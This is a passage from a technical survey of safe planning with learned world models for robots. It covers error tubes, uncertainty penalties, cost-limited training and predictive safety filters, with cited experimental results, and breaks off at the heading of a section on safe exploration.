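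One remedy is to use what the engineer knows about how the steps are related. If the whole ledge is the same rock, a single slip rate applies everywhere, so the 1,180 clean steps can be pooled and the risk is back to 5%. Another is to keep only models that make the whole record reasonably likely. The planner can then no longer compute the worst case one step at a time, and the problem is in general computationally intractable. A common compromise is to sample some complete models, such as the members of an ensemble, and accept a plan only if it meets the constraint in all of them. This is less conservative, but it doesn't protect against an error that all the sampled models share.

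### Error tubes

For numerical models, the planner can keep a distance from each limit that is at least as large as the possible deviation from the plan. Suppose the cart's model is wrong by at most 0.02 m per step, and steering feedback shrinks any existing deviation to 0.8 of its size at each step. If eₙ is the largest possible deviation after n steps, then

eₙ₊₁ = 0.8eₙ + 0.02

The deviation is at most 0.02 m after one step, 0.036 m after two and 0.089 m after ten. It never exceeds 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.10 m, however long the run lasts. In the earlier example without feedback, the same model error could reach 1.15 m in 20 steps.

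All positions within 0.10 m of the planned path form a tube around it, and the real cart stays inside. The planner therefore treats the last 0.10 m before the edge as forbidden, which control engineers call constraint tightening. If the cart has 0.25 m to spare on each side, the planned path can shift up to 0.15 m either way. If it has only 0.08 m to spare, the planner rejects the ledge, although most crossings would probably have gone well. The plan must also leave some steering range for the feedback. The 0.02 m figure has to hold everywhere in the tube, for every action the feedback might produce, because the real cart will seldom be exactly on the planned path.

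A learned model doesn't come with such a figure. Knuth, Chou and colleagues, in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, derive one from the training data. At each training point they know the model's error, because they have the real outcome to compare. Between points, they rely on the error's Lipschitz constant L_e, which is the most by which the error can change per unit of distance. If every point in a region is within distance b of a training point, and the largest error at the training points is e_T, then the error anywhere in the region is at most

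ε = L_e·b + e_T

In their one-dimensional illustration, L_e is 0.192, b is 0.363 and e_T is 0.116, which gives ε = 0.186.

To estimate L_e, the method draws a batch of random pairs of points, records the steepest change in error between any pair, and repeats this for many batches. It then fits an extreme-value distribution to the recorded maxima and uses the distribution's upper end, plus a confidence margin, as the estimate. This estimate is meant to be at least as large as the true L_e with 97.5% probability. The method needs three such constants, so all three estimates hold with a probability of about 93%, and in that case every plan is safe for its whole duration. However, the 97.5% figure is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. With finite batches, the samples could all miss a narrow patch of ice where the error changes faster than the estimate allows. The guarantee also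 requires the dynamics to be deterministic.

The planner grows a tree of possible paths, discarding any step that comes within ε of an obstacle or the edge of the region covered by data. While the robot moves, a controller chooses at each step the action that, according to the model, leads exactly to the next planned state. In the cart example, this feedback would shrink old deviations to 0 instead of 0.8 of their size, so only the latest step's error would remain and the tube would stay ε wide. The controller needs at least as many controls as state variables. A robot arm with a speed command for each joint meets this requirement, but a car does not.

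Knuth and colleagues tested the method in simulation against a planner that used a learned model without these checks. For a quadrotor with six state variables and six controls, the bound ε was 0.134. The largest deviation over 100 flights was about 0.01, less than a tenth of the bound. Without the checks, the largest deviation per flight averaged 10.6. When they added obstacles, none of 500 plans led to a collision. For a seven-joint arm moving around a table, ε was 0.111 and the largest deviation in 20 runs was 0.107, just within the bound. The arm had no collisions either, but its collision check only sampled positions inside the tube, so it could have missed a contact.

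### Margins that depend on the place

Chou, Ozay and Berenson extend the method to systems with fewer controls than state variables in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*. They train a contraction metric, a measure of distance under which feedback pulls the system back towards the plan at a steady rate λ. They also let the error bound vary with the state and action. The bound is the smallest value, over all training points, of the error at that point plus L_e times the distance to it. Plans close to training points with small error therefore have narrow tubes. The tubes widen elsewhere, and the planner discards a path if its tube touches an obstacle or leaves the covered region.

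Model error also weakens the feedback, because the model may be less accurate where the system has strayed from the plan. The effective contraction rate is λ minus a term proportional to L_e. With the reported constants, the rate falls from 0.09 to about 0.03 for a car and to slightly below zero for a quadrotor. The quadrotor's tube can therefore keep widening along the plan, which limits how long the plan can be.

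Chou and colleagues ran simulated tests on a car with four state variables, a quadrotor with six, and a rope, pulled at one end by a robot, with 22. Each system has only two controls. The table gives the number of tests in which the system left its tube, for their method and four alternatives.

| Margin | Car, 50 tests | Quadrotor, 65 tests | Rope, 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies by place, plan stays near data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
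| Average training error, plan stays near data | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error, plan stays near data | 0, but 19 had no plan | No plan in any test | 6 |
| Largest training error, plan may go anywhere | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Varies by place, plan may go anywhere | 43 | 65 | 9 |

A uniform margin equal to the largest training error was so wide on the quadrotor that no plan fitted. On the rope it was too narrow, because the error between training points can exceed the error at any of them. Staying near the data mattered at least as much as the margin. Average planning times ranged from one to nine minutes, so the method is too slow to replan while the robot moves.

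### Tubes learned from tracking errors

Compton, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Tube MPC*, give up the proof to gain speed. They plan for a hopping robot using a simple model, a point that moves at a chosen speed, and train a network to predict how far the real robot will stray from the point's path. The network receives the last 25 tracking errors and the planned movements. It was trained on 409,600 simulated runs of 20 seconds each, with the robot's physical parameters varied at random. The loss trains it to predict a margin that contains the error 90% of the time.

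The predicted tube is wide for fast movements and narrow for slow ones, so the planner can make the robot more precise by slowing it down. In a simulated test with a narrow gap, a fixed tube for speeds up to 0.2 m/s was too wide to fit through. A fixed tube for speeds up to 0.04 m/s fit, but the crossing took 40 seconds. With the learned tube, the robot moved fast in the open, slowed down in the gap and arrived in 20 seconds. The planner also ran on the real robot, where it replanned ten times a second and steered the robot through tight gaps between obstacles.

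A tube that is right 90% of the time offers much weaker protection than Knuth and colleagues' bound, because the 90% applies to single steps. If misses were independent, all 25 steps of a plan would stay inside the tube only 7% of the time. In practice misses cluster, so the true figure is higher. Compton and colleagues name the random training movements as the main limitation, since a planner chooses different movements, and the tube may be wrong more often on those.

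### Penalties for uncertainty

Tubes need a meaningful distance between states, which camera images don't provide. The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here λ is a weight and u is an uncertainty score. An error in the predicted next-state probabilities can throw off the planner's estimate of later reward by at most HR_max. So if λ is HR_max and u is never smaller than that error, measured as in the Simulation Lemma, the policy's penalised total reward in the model cannot exceed its real total reward. The same argument applies to the risk of failure, with u added to the predicted risk at each step. This is the Simulation Lemma's bound Hε again, except that only the uncertain steps add to it.

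The condition on u is hard to meet. In practice, u usually comes from an ensemble, whose networks can agree on a wrong prediction. The engineer also tunes λ by trial and error. The penalty then makes the policy more cautious but provides no guarantee.

MOPO, from 2020, used such a penalty to train policies inside a model learned from fixed recordings. CAP, from 2022, instead added the uncertainty to the predicted cost. It raised the weight on that uncertainty when the real cost exceeded the budget and lowered it when the real cost was below it. SafeDreamer, from 2024, applied cost limits to world models that learn from images. It plans in the latent space under a limit on predicted cost and also trains a policy under the same limit. Wang and colleagues list MOPO and SafeDreamer as representative defences.

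### Switching between a plan and a policy

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, found that a fixed limit on predicted cost works badly during training. The policy is unsafe at first, so nearly every plan has a high predicted cost. A low limit rejects these plans and the agent stops exploring, while a high limit leads to many violations. Their method, SPOWL, instead compares plans with the current policy. It predicts the policy's average reward and cost over three steps, adds an estimate of what follows, and keeps only plans that are at least as good on both. The agent then takes a plan's first action only if separate estimates of long-term reward and cost also favour it over the policy's action. Otherwise it follows the policy. In their tests, more than 60% of the actions came from plans.

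The table gives the average reward and cost per episode in Safety-Gymnasium after five million training steps. TD-MPC2 is a similar world-model method that ignores safety.

| Task | TD-MPC2, reward / cost | SafeDreamer, reward / cost | SPOWL, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
| PointPush1 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 18.7 / 1.8 |
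| PointButton1 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 19.0 / 0.3 |
| AntGoal1 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 38.9 / 2.0 |

SPOWL cut cost by at least 94% on every task. Its reward fell by only 2% on PointGoal1 but by 70% on PointButton1. SafeDreamer often reached zero cost by doing almost nothing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SafeDreamer because its best earlier results came from images, while every method here received position and distance readings.

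An agent can accumulate a high cost during training even if its final cost is low. On PointGoal1, SPOWL's cost during training averaged 0.0133 per step, or about 66,000 units over five million steps. That is a quarter of TD-MPC2's total, but still far too much for a machine that a single violation can damage.

### Training a robot policy inside a video model

*SafeDojo* (2026) does the trial and error inside the world model. It starts with a vision-language-action model that has already learned from collision-free demonstrations. A video model then predicts what the camera would show after each proposed movement. The video model is fine-tuned on 1,500 simulated runs for each group of four tasks, and half of those runs include collisions. One network scores the predicted frames for task success. Another uses the current latent state and the next eight actions to estimate the probability of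 touching an obstacle at each step.

For each situation, the policy proposes 16 imagined runs. Each run gets a reward score A_r and a cost score A_c that compare it with the other 15, and training makes runs with a high combined score more likely:

A = A_r − ηA_c

The cost of a run is the average contact probability over its 16 riskiest steps. The method raises the weight η if the average cost over the group exceeds 0.2 and lowers it otherwise.

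The benchmark, SafeLIBERO, has 16 simulated tasks with obstacles. The obstacles are close to the target in Level I, and further away but in the robot's path in Level II. All the methods trained on Level I. AEGIS corrects actions at run time, SafeVLA trains under a cost limit without a world model, and WMPO trains in a world model without a safety constraint. "Safe success" means finishing the task without touching an obstacle. The collision column is an average over the 16 tasks.

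| Method | Task success, Level I | Safe success, Level I | Runs with a collision, Level I | Safe success, Level II | Safe success, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 52% | 39% | 36% | 43% | 10% |
| AEGIS | 32% | 29% | 19% | 31% | 16% |
| SafeVLA | 54% | 45% | 29% | 50% | 36% |
| WMPO | 61% | 45% | 36% | 46% | 18% |
| SafeDojo | 65% | 53% | 27% | 50% | 70% |

SafeDojo had the highest safe success on Level I, mostly because it finished more tasks. It collided almost as often as SafeVLA. AEGIS had the fewest collisions but also finished the fewest tasks. SafeDojo's results on real Franka arms are more impressive. It completed 35 of 50 trials safely, compared with 18 for SafeVLA. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, although each task had only ten trials. Adapting to the real robots required 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no recordings of accidents.

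Staying under the predicted cost limit did not prevent collisions. At the checkpoint chosen for testing, the predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit of 0.2, but *SafeDojo* warns that this doesn't show that the real constraint holds. The cost measures the predicted danger of a run's worst moments, and the limit does not correspond to any particular collision rate. Training was also sensitive to the starting value of η. On one task, safe success was 38% when η started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

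### Generating plans that meet the constraints

Some planners generate a whole trajectory at once. In flow matching, a network learns to make many small changes that turn random noise into a plan resembling the recorded ones. This process doesn't enforce constraints, and the plan may contain jumps that no action could produce. *SAD-Flower* (Huang, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by adding a correction to the later changes. The correction has to move every state towards the safe set and every action towards its allowed range, and make each state follow from the one before it according to the transition model. The method computes the smallest correction that does this fast enough. The required speed is c/(1 − t)², where c is a constant and t runs from 0 to 1 during generation, so the conditions become very strict just before the plan is finished.

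Huang and colleagues prove that the finished plan meets all the conditions if a suitable correction exists at every moment, as one did in all their experiments. New constraints don't require retraining. However, the proof covers the real trajectory only if the transition model is right. If the model is slightly wrong, the real states can drift from the plan, as in any prediction without feedback, so a long plan may need a lot of extra clearance. They describe a version that includes this clearance, though they found no need to tighten the constraints further in their experiments.

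On the locomotion task Hopper, where a one-legged robot must keep its torso below a certain height, plans from ordinary flow matching exceeded the limit by 0.11 on average. With the corrections, the excess was zero and the reward fell from 1.02 to 0.93. On the two-legged Walker2d, the excess fell from 0.40 to zero and the reward from 1.07 to 0.89. SafeDiffuser, an earlier method that corrects only the states, kept clear of the obstacles in a large maze but planned actions outside the allowed range. Generating many plans and discarding the bad ones did not work either, because the network's training had not included the new constraints and it rarely produced a plan that satisfied them. All these violations were measured in the plans, so they don't show how often a robot would break the constraints when carrying them out.

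### Comparing the approaches

| | Worst plausible model | Error tubes | Penalties and predicted-cost limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Holds if the true model is in the set | Holds if the error bound is valid throughout the tube and the feedback works | None, unless the uncertainty score never understates the error |
| Scale | Mostly states that a computer can list | Up to 22 state variables in these tests | Camera images and vision-language-action models |
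| Lost performance | Severe if every step has its own worst case | Small near good data; a uniform margin can rule out every plan | 2% to 70% of the reward with SPOWL |

SAD-Flower is most similar to the tube methods if its plans include clearance for model error. Without that clearance, its guarantee covers only the planned motion, and the real motion may differ. A tube is the better choice when the state is a short list of measurements and a violation would be serious. With camera images, engineers mostly have to use penalties and cost limits. The collision rates above show that these need a separate check at run time.

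### Do margins make an agent useless?

Safety margins can keep an agent from getting anything done, as critics object, but varying the margin by place can help. SafeDreamer earned almost no reward on three tasks. Using the largest training error as a uniform margin left the quadrotor with no plan in 65 tests, because it applied the error of the worst place everywhere. A margin that varied by place produced a plan in all 65 of those tests, and none of the flights left its tube.

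Some of the lost reward also comes from the constraint itself and would be lost even with a perfect model. When Huang and colleagues lowered Hopper's height limit from 1.6 to 1.25, the reward fell from 0.93 to 0.17, because a robot that has to stay low can't jump far. An unknown share of SPOWL's lost reward also comes from its constraint, since TD-MPC2 earned some of its reward by driving through hazards.

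The part of the margin that allows for lack of data shrinks as data accumulates, at a rate that depends on the method. In the ledge example, a planner that judges the crossing as a whole would accept it after 59 clean crossings. A planner with a separate worst case for each step would need about 1,170, or about twice that if all 20 bounds have to hold together.

For tubes, the term L_e·b shrinks as the training points get closer together, but filling a region evenly takes far more points in high dimensions. The quadrotor's states and controls have 12 dimensions, so halving the spacing takes 2¹², or 4,096, times as many points, and Knuth and colleagues already used nine million. The term e_T, the error at the training points themselves, doesn't shrink with spacing, so reducing it may require a better model. In Knuth and colleagues' one-dimensional illustration, e_T accounts for 0.116 of the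 0.186 margin, so even unlimited data would remove less than 40% of it.

Planning from demonstrations can require much less data, because the data only have to be dense where the plans go. Chou and colleagues covered the 22-dimensional rope task with 41,000 points, drawn from three demonstrations and small variations around them, and every run stayed in its tube. A model may also need less data than its margin suggests. Huang and colleagues retrained Hopper's transition model on smaller and smaller shares of the recordings, and the plans stayed free of violations down to 1% of the data, but not at 0.1%.

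None of these papers measured how the margin for a single task shrinks as recordings accumulate, so the case that margins become small enough to be practical rests partly on the formulas. The formulas also suggest where to collect more data. If the planner rejects a useful route because the tube is too wide at one narrow point, a few recordings near that point will help more than thousands elsewhere.

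## Checking each action before it is carried out

A safety filter checks each proposed action just before the robot carries it out. If the action might leave the robot unable to avoid a failure, the filter replaces it with a safer one. The check doesn't depend on how the action was chosen, so the same filter can work with a planner, a cloned policy or a human operator. But it does rely on a learned model. In the experiments below, filters often cut failures by half or more without eliminating them, and they also blocked many safe actions.

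### States from which failure can still be avoided

Suppose the cart is driving towards the edge of the ravine at 1 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 0.5 m/s every second. It needs 1 m to stop. At 0.8 m from the edge, the cart has not failed yet, but it can no longer stop in time. If it can't steer away either, it is in the unsafe set, the set of states from which every choice of actions ends in failure. The filter has to keep the cart out of the whole unsafe set, which is larger than the failure set F.

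Computing the unsafe set exactly is usually too hard, so many filters use a backup policy, such as braking as hard as possible. They then need to know only whether this one policy would keep the system safe. Mootz and colleagues write the set of recoverable states as

C = { x : x₀, …, x_H ∉ F and x_H ∈ T }

Here x₀ = x, and each later state follows from the one before when the backup policy acts. T is a set of safe states in which the backup policy can keep the system for ever. For the cart, T contains the states in which it is standing still on solid ground. The check has three steps:

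1. Predict the state that the proposed action leads to.
2. Simulate the backup policy from that state for H steps.
3. If the simulated run avoids F and ends in T, allow the action. Otherwise, carry out the backup policy's action instead.

Suppose the cart is 1.3 m from the edge and each action lasts 0.2 seconds. Driving on would bring it to 1.1 m, where it could still stop, so the filter allows it. Driving on again would bring it to 0.9 m, too close to stop in time, so the filter brakes instead, and the cart stops 0.1 m from the edge.

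If the model is exact and the system starts in C, the system never fails. An allowed action leads to a state in C by definition. If an action is refused, the system follows the backup policy for one step and is still in C, because the rest of the simulated run is safe and the backup policy can extend it by another step inside T. This argument does not hold if the model is wrong. For example, if the brakes slow the cart by only 0.45 m/s every second, the cart needs 1.11 m to stop, so if it starts braking 1.1 m from the edge, it goes over.

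Running this simulation at every step is called model predictive shielding. The method is simple, but how well it works depends on the backup policy. If the backup policy can only brake, the filter stops the cart even when the cart could have turned away and kept going.

### Searching for a safe continuation

A predictive safety filter does not rely on one fixed backup policy. At every step, it searches for a sequence of N actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} that solves

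minimise ‖a − u₀‖², subject to every predicted state being safe and the last one being in T

where a is the proposed action. The robot carries out u₀ and the filter searches again at the next step. If the proposed action has a safe continuation, u₀ equals a. If not, the filter makes the smallest change that works, so it may slow the cart slightly instead of stopping it.

Earlier filters of this kind mostly used equations from physics, which engineers may not have, or Gaussian processes, which become slow with large datasets. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, present UPSi, which uses an ensemble of neural networks. It predicts a reachable set for each future step, meaning a region that contains every state the system could be in by then. The regions are ellipsoids around a planned path. With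 a single state variable, each region is an interval, and its half-width p grows as

pₙ₊₁ = c·pₙ + b·σ + eₙ

Here c is the factor by which one step, including steering feedback, stretches or shrinks an existing deviation. The random noise has a predicted standard deviation σ and never exceeds b standard deviations. The last term, eₙ, accounts for the error from treating curved dynamics as straight over short distances. The error tubes in the previous section use the same kind of recursion.

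Those tubes had to cover the model's error. UPSi's regions cover only the environment's randomness, and a separate certainty condition keeps the plan out of places where the model is poor. For one state variable, the condition is

aleatoric variance / (aleatoric variance + epistemic variance) ≥ ξ

When there are several variables, UPSi averages this ratio over them. In the earlier example of braking distances, the ratio is 0.98 on gravel, almost 1 on ice and 0.09 on wet leaves, so a threshold ξ of 0.9 rules out only the leaves. Because the condition uses a ratio, it allows more disagreement where the environment is noisier. For example, an epistemic variance of 0.01 m² would pass on ice, where the ratio would be 0.92, but fail on gravel, where it would be 0.5.

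Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the predicted regions contain every state the real system can reach. The proof assumes that, wherever the certainty condition holds, the ensemble's average prediction is right and its noise estimate is not too small. The engineer must also know bounds on the noise and on how abruptly the dynamics can change. The method also needs an initial controller that keeps the system safe in some region, and this region grows as data arrive. With further assumptions about the feedback and the set T, Frauenknecht and colleagues also prove that a safe continuation exists at every step. The assumption about the average prediction is the most doubtful, because the networks can all make the same wrong prediction.

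They checked the predicted regions on a simulated cart that balances a pole. With the noise bound and the smoothness constants known in advance, all 100,000 runs stayed inside the regions. For the learning experiments, they simplified the filter by leaving out the feedback and the curvature term and requiring certainty only along the planned path, which "break[s] the formal guarantees". If this version finds no solution, it follows the rest of the last plan that passed. If that plan runs out, the filter lets the proposed action through unchecked.

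The table compares the simplified UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses an ensemble but has no certainty condition. Each range covers eight training runs.

| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Steps without a solution, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Steps without a solution, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Actions changed in tests, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
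| Actions changed in tests, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Time per step, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.3–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

UPSi led to fewer constraint violations during training than XMPSC on all three tasks, most clearly on the last two, and the agent earned about as much reward as one without a filter. UPSi changed most of the drone's actions, though many of these changes may have been tiny. The method is not yet practical for systems like drones, which can't wait ten seconds for each command. The drone's regions were also narrow, covering only 40% of the predicted random variation, so the improvement in safety doesn't show that the regions contained the drone's real motion.

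### Hazards that are hard to write down

Predictive filters need a formula for the constraint. For a robot lifting an open bag of sweets, the constraint might be that nothing spills. This is hard to write in terms of positions and speeds, but a spill is easy to see in a camera image. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a world model to build a filter from such images.

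Their method uses the safety Bellman equation. Let ℓ(s) be a margin that is negative in the failure set and positive outside it, such as the distance to the edge of the ravine. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the system will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

where f(s, a) is the next state. In words, the value of a state is either its own margin or the value of the best state reachable in one step, whichever is smaller. If the safest route takes the cart to 1.5 m, then 0.4 m, then 0.9 m from the edge, the value at the start of the route is 0.4. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. An ordinary reward adds up over time, so a good stretch can make up for a bad one, but here a single failure makes the value negative. The equation also provides a backup policy, which is to take the action that leads to the highest value.

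In the world-model version, a latent state z replaces s and the model predicts the next one:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

The average E is needed if the model's predictions are random, but it can hide a risk. If an action leads to a value of 1 with 90% probability and −1 with 10% probability, the average is 0.8, so the action looks safe despite a 10% chance of failure. Nakamura and colleagues mention taking the worst of several sampled predictions as a more cautious option.

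For a real Franka robot arm and a bag of Skittles, they built the filter as follows:

1. They recorded 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 runs in which the arm lifted the bag without a spill, and 150 with a spill.
2. They trained a world model on all the runs.
3. They labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier on the latent states. Its output serves as the margin ℓ.
4. They learned V and the backup policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model, without any further spills. In practice, this uses a slightly discounted form of the equation so that the learning settles on one solution.
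5. At run time, the model predicts the latent state after the proposed action. If V there is above a small positive threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

People only have to label failures they can see, not demonstrate recoveries. The difference between the failure set and the unsafe set showed up in a simulated task, where an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected it only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but the value V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

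Over 50 runs of this task, the unfiltered policy toppled a red block 36% of the time, although its training had penalised this. With the filter, the rate fell to 20% and safe successes rose from 64% to 80%, though the size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain with only 50 runs. Another filter, based on the estimated probability of a violation, was very sensitive to its threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced violations from 28% to 22% but increased unfinished runs from 4% to 70%.

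On the real arm, they used the filter with two cloned policies. The first had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, which never showed that lifting the bag from the wrong end causes a spill. Without the filter, it spilled in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and 3 of those spills were a single sweet. The filter didn't hinder the second policy, which had learned a safe grasp and spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

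The filter also prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth. It failed with classic and peanut M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags but the model could not predict how they would move.

Their filter must be retrained for every new constraint. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with a picture at run time. For a robot that sweeps objects across a table, the picture might show objects in a region that must temporarily stay clear. The margin is based on how much the current latent state differs from that of the picture. During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden one, so the filter learns to avoid whichever image it receives later. Conformal calibration sets how similar a state must be to the pictured one to count as a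 failure. It does not cover the learned value V, so errors in V can still let a dangerous action through.

### Failures missing from the training data

A world model can predict only the kinds of outcome it has learned about. Sometimes the resulting error is harmless. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a model of a simulated car on data without right turns, the filter was too cautious, treating states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

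The opposite error is dangerous. In Seo and colleagues' car example, no training run had entered the obstacle, and the model predicted that the car could jump out of it. The safety Bellman equation makes this worse through another form of model exploitation, because it uses the action with the highest predicted value. Driving into the obstacle looks like a way to escape, so the filter may allow it and the backup policy may even choose it.

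Their remedy, UNISafe, treats high epistemic uncertainty as a failure. It replaces the margin with

ℓ̃ = min{ ℓ(z), κ(τ − u) }

where u is the uncertainty of the predicted step, measured by ensemble disagreement, τ is a threshold set by conformal calibration, and κ is a positive scaling factor. If u exceeds τ, the new margin is negative even if the predicted state looks perfectly safe. The value V looks ahead, so the filter steers the robot away before it reaches a point where every action is uncertain. If even the backup policy's action is too uncertain, a further version stops the robot and calls for a person.

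They tested the remedy on a simulated car with 1,000 expert runs, which never came dangerously close to the obstacle, and 50 random ones. The filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe without the uncertainty term and 5% with it. From 181 difficult starting points, the backup policy avoided the obstacle 63% of the time without the term and 82% with it. This advantage depended on having little data. With 500 random runs instead of 50, both versions classified states with 97% accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe states.

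The next table extends the earlier block-pulling results to a cloned policy and to harder blocks that vary in size, weight and friction. Each cell gives safe successes, then failures. The remaining runs were unfinished.

| Policy and blocks | No filter | Filter without uncertainty | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reward, usual blocks | 58% / 41% | 68% / 30% | 72% / 20% |
| Cloned, usual blocks | 52% / 44% | 42% / 51% | 57% / 15% |
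| Trained by reward, harder blocks | 48% / 52% | 51% / 49% | 64% / 22% |
| Cloned, harder blocks | 17% / 58% | 18% / 62% | 38% / 31% |

UNISafe cut failures by roughly half to two thirds. The filter without uncertainty raised the failure rate of the cloned policy, probably because some of its replacement actions were worse than the ones they replaced. UNISafe also left more runs unfinished. For the cloned policy with the usual blocks, the share rose from 4% to 28%. The filter replaced between 22% and 40% of all actions.

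Seo and colleagues also trained a policy with a penalty for uncertainty, like those in the previous section. It failed in 63% of runs with the usual blocks and 95% with the harder ones. Adding UNISafe's check at run time reduced these rates to 26% and 36%, so the penalty during training could not replace the check, at least on this task.

They then tested the filter on a real Franka arm that had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower without knocking it over. The model learned from 720 runs, including 90 failures. The researchers had the arm repeat the commands from 50 recorded runs in which the tower had collapsed, this time with a filter switched on. The tower fell in 82% of the repeats with the filter that ignored uncertainty, and in 8% with UNISafe, which replaced 19% of the actions. The researchers had made the other filter stricter to give it a fair chance. The blocks always started in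 the same arrangement, so the test doesn't show how well UNISafe would work on a different tower.

UNISafe still depends on the uncertainty estimate rising when the model is wrong. It would probably not have helped with Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, where ensemble disagreement fell as the error grew.

### The cost in refused safe actions

A filter that refuses every action is safe but useless. If the latent state leaves out something that matters, a safe situation and a dangerous one can have the same latent state, and the filter must either allow an action in both or refuse it in both. To prevent dangerous actions, it then has to refuse some safe ones. Mootz and colleagues measure how many safe actions a filter refuses for this reason.

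They start with recorded transitions, each labelled safe or hazardous. A transition is a hazard if the backup policy can no longer keep the system safe after the action. No two camera recordings give exactly the same latent state, so they group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. Here is an example with 100 safe transitions and 10 hazards:

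| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 9 |

Cells B and D contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 8)/100, or 38%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and must not accept any recorded hazard has to refuse everything in B and D, including 38 safe transitions. Refusing only these two cells is enough, so 38% is the smallest possible share.

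The general proof is the same. If cell j contains aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards, the filter must refuse every transition in each cell with bⱼ ≥ 1. The number of safe transitions it refuses is therefore at least the sum of aⱼ over those cells, and dividing that sum by the total number of safe transitions gives the overlap.

A single hazard in cell B accounts for 30 of the 38 refusals. The engineer could accept that hazard, which would lower refusals to 8%, but the check would then miss one hazard in ten. An encoder that placed the hazard in cell D would also lower refusals to 8%, without missing any hazards.

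The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero, so the measure is useful only for comparing latent states at the same resolution. The bound also doesn't apply to a trained classifier, which can make different decisions within a cell.

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in the simulated maze with a ball and a block described earlier. In the first, a classifier takes the planner's own latent state as input. In the second, the safety labels also help train the world model. In the third, a separate encoder learns from the safety labels alone, and the world model is unchanged. The thresholds of all three filters were calibrated to accept 2% of hazards. The refusals in the table are for recorded random actions, while the last two columns come from runs with a planner.

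| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in a contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| Planner's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 7% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and far fewer runs ended in a contact. The other two filters had slightly fewer contacts, partly because they stopped the ball before it got far. Among runs with a reachable goal, 61% and 68% ended with neither a goal nor a contact under these two filters, compared with 22% under the separate encoder.

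Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state produced the same result for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter with the separate encoder was correct for both scenes in 86% of pairs. Training the world model with labels raised the latent-state filter's score only from 0% to 10%.

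A filter can be too cautious because its classifier is poorly trained, as well as because information is missing. The same type of classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the true positions of the ball and the block, more than it refused with the separate encoder.

Stricter limits on accepted hazards make the filters refuse more safe actions. When the share of hazards accepted fell from 2% to 0.2%, the share of safe actions refused rose from 30% to 67% with the planner's latent state, and from 16% to 28% with the separate encoder. When 20% of hazards were accepted, all three filters refused only about 4% of safe actions. Even a 2% limit may be too lenient for a long run, because it applies to each hazard separately. If one proposed action in six is a hazard, as in the random recordings, and misses are independent, a run of 60 actions has an 18% chance of including at least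 one accepted hazard.

A separate encoder is a fairly easy improvement because it leaves the planner and the world model unchanged. But it can recover only information present in the images and other sensor readings. If a bag is open on the far side, out of the camera's view, the robot needs another camera or a different sensor to detect the opening.

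## Exploring without breaking the constraints

A safety filter keeps an agent near the states that its model describes well, which also keeps it away from the data that would improve the model. To explore safely, the agent has to start from behaviour it knows to be safe and extend it in small steps. The proofs that this works cover systems with smooth dynamics, and the methods that closely follow the proofs have run only on small systems. In experiments on larger systems, agents rarely failed during learning, but only after a lot of data had been collected without safety constraints.

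### Why optimistic exploration causes failures

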